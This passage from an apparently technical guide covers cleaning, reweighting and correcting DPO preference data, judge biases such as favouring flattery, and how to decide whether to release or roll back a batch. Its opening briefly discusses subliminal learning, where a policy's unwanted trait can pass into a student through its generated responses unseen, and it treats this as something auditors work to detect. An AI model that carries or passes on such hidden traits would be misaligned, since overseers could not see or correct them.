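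How far this applies to ordinary training is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. Most of these experiments also train the student to imitate the teacher's text, whereas DPO makes one response in a preference pair more likely and the other less. If both responses come from the same policy, part of any hidden signal could cancel out.

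Iterative DPO does meet the original condition, because the policy that writes the responses and the policy that trains on them share a base model. If a policy version has an unwanted trait, removing the rows that mention the trait may not be enough, so all the responses that version wrote are suspect. The provenance record identifies them. The auditor can then train one copy of the model on those responses and another on responses from an unaffected version, and ask both copies questions that would bring out the trait.

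## Correcting the data and deciding whether to train on it

A repair that fixes one fault can do harm when applied to another. If a script stored the chosen and rejected responses in the wrong columns, the developer should reverse the labels. If the labels are right but the better responses contain flattery more often, reversing the labels would remove the flattery and would also teach the policy to write worse answers.

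| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| A script reversed or lost verdicts | Rebuild the rows from the raw verdicts |
| The prompt is unusable, or both responses are bad | Remove the row |
| The judge makes random mistakes | Collect more pairs, or use a loss that allows for flipped labels |
| The judge favours a trait | Label the rows again with a better judge, or correct the loss with human labels |
| Correct labels reward a trait that accompanies quality | Add pairs in which the better response lacks the trait |
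| Some kinds of prompt are too rare | Give their rows more weight, or collect more of them |
| Rows overlap with the test | Remove them from the training data |
| Nobody can find the cause | Withhold the release |

Reweighting is the simplest of these when the developer knows how the selection worked. In the earlier example with four responses per prompt, the hardest prompts yielded a pair in 19% of cases and the medium ones in 88%. Dividing each pair's loss by its prompt's chance of yielding a pair makes both kinds of prompt count equally. But a wrong label on a hard prompt then counts almost five times as much as one on a medium prompt. Reweighting also can't restore a kind of prompt that has no pairs.

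### Removing suspect rows or reversing them

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four public datasets. Most of the methods use GPT-4o, reward models or text statistics to find suspect labels, then either remove those pairs or reverse their labels. In the main experiment, Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the original and cleaned versions of each dataset. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' responses.

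The most consistent method used a committee of six public reward models. It removed a pair if more than half of them scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. The table shows the average scores, which are comparable only within a column:

| Cleaning | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Committee, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
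| Committee, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Removal by the committee also raised the score in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and training algorithm, although one of the two exceptions was a large drop, from 6.92 to 4.31. Across five base models, it helped in 15 of 20 cases, and all five failures were on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The failures on UltraFeedback matter for a dataset of judge verdicts because UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, is probably the most similar of the four datasets.

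Some of the gain could come from preferences that the committee and the scorer share, since they are all reward models. Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare the responses, but they counted ties as successes for the cleaned data. If 20% of comparisons are ties, two equally good models would each get a "win-tie rate" of 60%. Yeh and Li suggest removing 20% to 30% of the data, but their results don't show a consistent best share. They varied the share for two methods, and with one of them, every share from 10% to 40% lowered the score on UltraFeedback.

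Reversing labels did worse than removing them partly because many of the suspect rows had poor prompts, and reversing the preference between two generic answers to a poor prompt doesn't help. Yeh and Li read 50 pairs that the committee had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found many such prompts, such as bare greetings or requests for product descriptions without any data about the products.

Reversing the labels that a filter flags improves accuracy only if more than half of them are wrong. Suppose people have checked 400 pairs and found 60 wrong labels, and a filter flags 80 of the 400, of which 30 are wrong. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 320 with 30 errors, which raises accuracy from 85% to 91%. Reversing their labels fixes 30 and breaks 50, which lowers accuracy to 80%. The same rule explains why reversal worked for Skywork-Reward-V2, where people agreed with 92% of the reversals they reviewed.

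Yeh and Li couldn't do this calculation for their 13 methods, because nobody knows which labels in the public datasets are right. They call for a benchmark with partly verified labels. A developer who has a human-checked sample can test any filter on that sample before applying it to the whole dataset.

Cleaning can also erase minority views. If 30% of people prefer the shorter explanation of the sea, a committee that favours the longer one may flag every label recording that preference. After cleaning, all the remaining labels would favour the longer explanation. They would look more consistent but reflect people's preferences less accurately. The developer should therefore keep pairs on which human labellers disagreed, store how many chose each response, and count the removed rows by topic and type of user.

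### A loss that allows for random flips

If the errors are random, the developer can keep every row and change the loss instead. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, trace the best-known version, robust DPO, to a 2024 paper by Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of flipped labels, $z$ the term in brackets in the DPO loss, and $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$ the ordinary loss. The loss with the label reversed is $\ell(-z)$. Robust DPO uses

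$$\ell_{\text{robust}}(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random flips, this equals the loss that the correct label would have given. A stored label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, so the average of the numerator is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(z)\big] = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)$$

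and dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ leaves $\ell(z)$.

For the row about the sea, $z$ was 0.5 after some training, with a loss of 0.474 for the correct label and 0.974 for the flipped one. If 20% of labels are flipped, the robust loss is $(0.8 \times 0.474 - 0.2 \times 0.974)/0.6 = 0.307$ when the stored label is right and 1.141 when it is flipped. The average over both cases is $0.8 \times 0.307 + 0.2 \times 1.141 = 0.474$, which matches the loss for the correct label, as intended. Ordinary DPO would average 0.574.

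The correction breaks down as $\varepsilon$ approaches one half. At 45%, the same row has a loss of −1.78 if its label is right and 3.22 if it is flipped. The average is still 0.474, but it takes far more rows for these differences to average out. The developer also has to know $\varepsilon$ very precisely. With an estimate of 45%, give or take five points, the divisor could be anything from 0.2 to zero.

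Robust DPO can do more harm than ordinary DPO when labelling errors are systematic. Suppose a quarter of the pairs involve flattery, and the judge mislabels 80% of those and none of the rest. The overall error rate is 20%, so the developer sets $\varepsilon = 0.2$. At the start of training, ordinary DPO pushes the policy towards the wrong answer on the flattery pairs with $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 60\%$ of the strength it would have if every label on those pairs were wrong. Robust DPO divides every push by $1 - 2\varepsilon = 0.6$, which raises this to 100%.

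Data may still need cleaning even when a robust loss suits its errors. Yeh and Li also trained with a noise-robust version of DPO. Without cleaning, it scored below ordinary DPO on all four datasets, and committee cleaning raised its score on each one. Their settings may not have suited the method, so this is weak evidence against it.

### Correcting labels during training

Robust DPO applies one error rate to the whole dataset. PLC-DPO instead estimates during training whether each label is right, flipped or uninformative because the two responses are about equally good. It works in four steps:

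1. Calculate $z$ for each pair, subtract its running average and divide by its running standard deviation.
2. Turn the result into three weights that add up to one. A high value favours "right", a low value favours "flipped", and a value near zero favours "tie".
3. Use the weights to mix three losses: ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a loss that discourages a strong preference either way.
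4. Blend this mixture with the ordinary loss, relying on the ordinary loss where the weights are indecisive. During the first 7% of training, use only the ordinary loss.

Cho and colleagues tested it by flipping random labels in two datasets and training Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the win rate against a DPO model trained on the same flipped data. ROPO is an earlier method that combines a noise-aware loss with repeated filtering.

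| Labels flipped | PLC-DPO, Nectar | ROPO, Nectar | PLC-DPO, ORPO-mix | ROPO, ORPO-mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 50.0% | 25.9% | 50.9% | 50.3% |
| 20% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 60.5% | 62.0% |
| 30% | 72.3% | 69.3% | 69.5% | 68.7% |

PLC-DPO's main advantage over ROPO is that it didn't damage the model when no errors were added. It also did well with uninformative pairs. When Cho and colleagues replaced 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback with pairs of equally scored responses, PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO on the same data was 68.5%, up from 58.3% with no replacements. The method needs no extra passes through the model, so it takes about as much compute as DPO.

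Most of these win rates come from a Skywork reward model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also used to compare outputs on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, for models trained without added errors. The win rate against DPO was 56.75% for PLC-DPO and 56.5% for ROPO, which is no real difference between the two methods.

The weights are also a poor way to find wrong labels. Cho and colleagues flipped hard pairs and measured how often a flipped pair got a higher "flipped" weight than an untouched one, where guessing would give 50%. This happened only 29% of the time with a flip rate of 5%, and 59% of the time with a flip rate of 30%. With random flips at a rate of 20%, it happened 73% of the time. Some untouched pairs surely had wrong labels already, but a developer still shouldn't use these weights to reverse labels in the stored dataset. Cho and colleagues also say that the weights don't certify which labels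 are right.

Systematic bias is a more serious problem because the evidence comes from the policy being trained. If the flattering response wins in most pairs, the policy soon learns to favour flattery, and $z$ becomes low in the pairs where the plain response won. The method may then reverse the labels that contradict the bias. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that $z$ can mislead when the policy and its frozen copy share systematic errors, which is likely in the later rounds of a self-updating dataset.

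### Subtracting the judge's bias from the loss

Correcting a systematic bias takes information from outside the loop. Debiased DPO, by Xia and colleagues, gets it from the human-checked sample. It starts with the ordinary DPO loss on all the judge's labels, $L_{\text{judge}}$. On the $n$ checked pairs, the developer can calculate the loss with either label, and the average difference is an estimate of the bias in that loss. Subtracting it gives

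$$L_{\text{debiased}} = L_{\text{judge}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell_i(\text{judge's label}) - \ell_i(\text{human label})\big]$$

The weights $w_i$ adjust for any difference between the responses in the checked pairs and those in the dataset. They all equal 1 if the checked pairs are a simple random sample of the dataset.

Suppose the loss on all the judge's labels is 0.60. On the checked pairs, it is 0.58 with the judge's labels and 0.66 with the human ones. The estimated bias is $0.58 - 0.66 = -0.08$, so the debiased loss is $0.60 - (-0.08) = 0.68$. The policy fits the judge's labels better than the human ones, which made its loss look 0.08 too low. Prediction-powered inference uses the same correction, here applied to a training loss instead of a pass rate.

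Only disagreements affect the correction. If people agree with the judge on a pair, its two losses are equal and cancel. If they disagree, the difference between the losses is exactly $-z$, with $z$ measured in favour of the judge's choice, so

$$L_{\text{debiased}} = L_{\text{judge}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{disagreements}} w_i z_i$$

The 0.08 could therefore come from 64 disagreements in 400 checked pairs, with an average $z$ of 0.5. If the judge favours markdown, most of those 64 will be pairs in which markdown wrongly won. The policy has to favour markdown less to lower $z$ on them, and that carries over to the pairs nobody checked.

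The formula also shows why adding the human-labelled rows to the rest isn't enough. In a dataset of 50,000 pairs, each row has a weight of 1/50,000 in the ordinary loss, while each disagreement has a weight of 1/400 in the correction. However, a large model could memorise the 64 pairs, because $z$ has no lower limit. The developer should hold back some human labels to check whether the improvement extends to other pairs.

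Xia and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, summaries and dialogue. In the main tests they flipped 40% of the labels at random, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the data. The last row of the table uses a real weak judge, Qwen3 1.7B, which agreed 62% of the time with a larger Qwen3 model standing in for people. The figures are win rates, comparable only within a row:

| Task | DPO on the mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on correct labels only |
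|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

In the first three rows, the method closed between 77% and 92% of the gap to correct labels. But those rows use random flips, which robust DPO is also designed to handle, so they don't test the method's intended use. With the weak judge, the method closed about 60% of the gap, but the larger model both supplied the "human" labels and judged the result. Xia and colleagues don't compare the method with DPO trained only on the correctly labelled fifth of the data, so it is unclear how much the judge's labels contributed.

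They also derive a limit on how far the resulting policy's reward falls short of the best achievable. It is on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\beta c}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\lVert \hat w - w \rVert\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of judge labels, $\nu$ is how often the judge and people disagree, $v$ measures how flexible the policy is, and $\lVert \hat w - w \rVert$ is the error in the weights. The constant $c$ is the smallest value that the weights or the reference policy's probabilities can take. Whole responses have tiny probabilities, so the limit is far too loose to use as a number, but its form is informative. A judge that disagrees with people on 10% of pairs needs a quarter as many human labels as one that disagrees on 40%. An error in the weights, on the other hand, doesn't shrink as $N$ grows.

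**The weights can become unreliable when a different model wrote the responses**, as happens when the human labels come from an earlier round or another dataset. The weight of a pair is then the probability that the current policy would write its two responses, divided by the probability that the model that wrote them would. This weight is the product of the probability ratios for every token. If each token in two 100-token responses is 5% more likely under the current policy, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000.

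A few such pairs can dominate the estimate. A common measure of how many labels remain useful is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. If 399 pairs have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the 400 labels are as useful as only about 24 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights makes the estimate more stable but reintroduces some bias. If the current policy writes a kind of response that the old model never wrote, weighting can't correct for it, because the checked sample has no examples of it. The weights also adjust only for differences in responses, so they don't correct for a change in the prompts.

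Xia and colleagues propose a second method, DIPO, which tolerates larger errors in the weights if the judge is accurate. But it requires generating and judging new responses throughout training. Checking a fresh random sample of the current dataset is usually simpler and avoids estimating the weights. If doubtful pairs are deliberately oversampled, the weights can be calculated from the known sampling rates.

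### Changing the reward model instead of the data

If a reward model supplies the labels, a developer may be able to reduce its bias and label the data again. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) reduced bias without retraining the reward model. They measured five traits in 500 examples: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most consistently with each trait. When the reward model scored new responses, they fixed those neurons at their median values so that the traits would affect the score less.

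The results depended on the reward model. With GRM, which has 2 billion parameters, fixing 1.7% of the neurons lowered the share of pairs won by the longer response from 54.9% to 51.7%. For exclamation marks, the share fell from 67.6% to 61.9%. With a larger model, FsfairX, the selection procedure chose only 0.085% of the neurons, and the shares hardly changed. For bold text, the share rose slightly, from 67.1% to 68.3%.

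An ordinary length penalty has a much stronger effect. With GRM, it cut the longer response's share of wins from 54.9% to 25.7%, replacing a mild preference for long answers with a strong one for short answers. Llama 3 8B won 40.2% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on the resulting labels, compared with 47.5% after training on GRM's original labels and 50.1% after training on labels from the modified GRM.

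However, Llama also improved slightly with the modified FsfairX, from 49.7% to 51.2%, even though that intervention had barely changed how often the traits won. Some of these gains may therefore have little to do with the five biases. In Gemma 2 9B, another model trained on GRM's labels, the intervention prevented only about an eighth of the increase in response length.

Shinoda and colleagues point out that the neuron method covers only traits chosen in advance and that tuning it on a small sample could cause overfitting. It also requires access to the reward model's internal activity, which developers don't have when the judge is behind an API. Debiased DPO needs more human labels, but it lets people decide how much length or formatting should count, while the neuron method reduces a trait's effect whether or not people value it.

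### More labels or better checks?

Developers can reasonably disagree about whether to spend limited human time on audits or on training labels. One argument for labels is that an audit doesn't improve the model by itself. If the developer already knows that the judge is poor at refusals, another 400 checks will only confirm it, while training on 400 human-labelled refusals could improve the policy. Human labels also keep a self-trained judge from drifting without limit, and Debiased DPO gives each one far more influence than an ordinary row has.

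A few hundred labels are more useful for checking a dataset than for correcting it, because they can correct almost nothing directly. Suppose 12% of the labels in a dataset of 50,000 are wrong. People who relabel 400 random pairs will fix about 48 of the 6,000 errors. The same 400 labels measure the error rate to within about three points, and they may expose a fault that affects thousands of rows and is easy to fix.

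On balance, the developer should use the first few hundred labels of each round to check a random sample, because without that check they don't know which repair to choose. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels, so the next thousand are usually more useful as training data in the areas where the check found problems. A label used in training can't independently test that training, so the developer should divide the sample between training and testing in advance.

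### A release decision

Suppose a frozen judge has labelled 50,000 new pairs, 40,000 from logged user requests and 10,000 from generated prompts. People have checked 400 random pairs from each source without seeing the judge's verdicts. The figures below are invented, and the limits only illustrate the method. A developer should set limits for the actual use before seeing the results.

| Check | Logged requests | Generated prompts | Illustrative limit |
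|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the checked sample | 9%, ± 3 points | 24%, ± 4 points | 15% |
| Flattering response wins according to the judge, where only one response flatters | 51% of 8,000 pairs | 78% of 3,000 pairs | Within 10 points of people's choices |
| Flattering response wins according to people, in the checked pairs of this kind | 50% of 80 pairs | 52% of 120 pairs | None |
| Share of pairs with human labels | 1% | 4% | 10%, but only if the judge learns from its own labels |
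| Pairs with a prompt from the sealed test set | 37 | 0 | 0 |

The error rate over the whole batch is $0.8 \times 9\% + 0.2 \times 24\% = 12\%$. This is below the limit, so someone who checked only the overall rate would release the whole batch.

Based on the breakdown, the developer removes the 37 overlapping pairs and releases the other 39,963 pairs from logged requests. The errors in these pairs show no sign of favouring flattery, and ordinary DPO can tolerate a 9% error rate if the errors are random. The developer withholds the 10,000 generated pairs because the judge rewards flattery in them and people don't.

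Removing the flattering openings and running the judge again probably won't fix enough errors. If the judge had picked the flattering response as often as people did in the 120 checked pairs, it would have picked it about 31 fewer times. Fixing 31 of the 96 errors would leave 65, or 16%, which is still over the limit. The developer needs to read the remaining errors and look for a second fault before checking a new sample.

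If the generated prompts were the only source of something essential, such as refusals, the developer could train on them with Debiased DPO as a trial. People comparing answers would then have to prefer the trial model's to those of a model trained without the prompts. If the logged requests had the same fault, or nobody could tell which rows had it, it would be better to withhold the whole batch.

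### What to roll back later

Some faults are found only after training. Suppose someone discovers two rounds later that a script recorded timed-out judge calls as losses in 1,200 of the released pairs. Deleting those pairs prevents further training on them, but the current policy has already learned from them and has generated the responses for two newer batches.

The developer should first stop the pipeline from storing new rows, then use the provenance records and release numbers to find everything that depends on the faulty release:

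| Item | Action |
|---|---|
| The faulty release | Withdraw it, but keep the file so that others can reproduce the fault. Issue a corrected release under a new number |
| Policies trained on it, and all later ones that started from them | Return to the last policy from before the release, and retrain |
| Reward models or judges trained on it | Restore the earlier version, and have it judge again whatever the faulty one labelled |
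| Responses written by the affected policies | Set them aside until a sample shows whether they carry the fault |
| Filters, thresholds and published results based on it | Recalculate them |

A full rollback may be excessive for 1,200 bad rows in 40,000. To find out, the developer can retrain the first affected policy on the corrected release and compare it with the original on the kinds of prompt that timed out most often. If people see no difference, the developer can keep using the current policy while repairing the data. If the retrained version is clearly better, the developer has to rerun the two later rounds from it, which is possible only if the old policy, the judge and the raw verdicts were kept.
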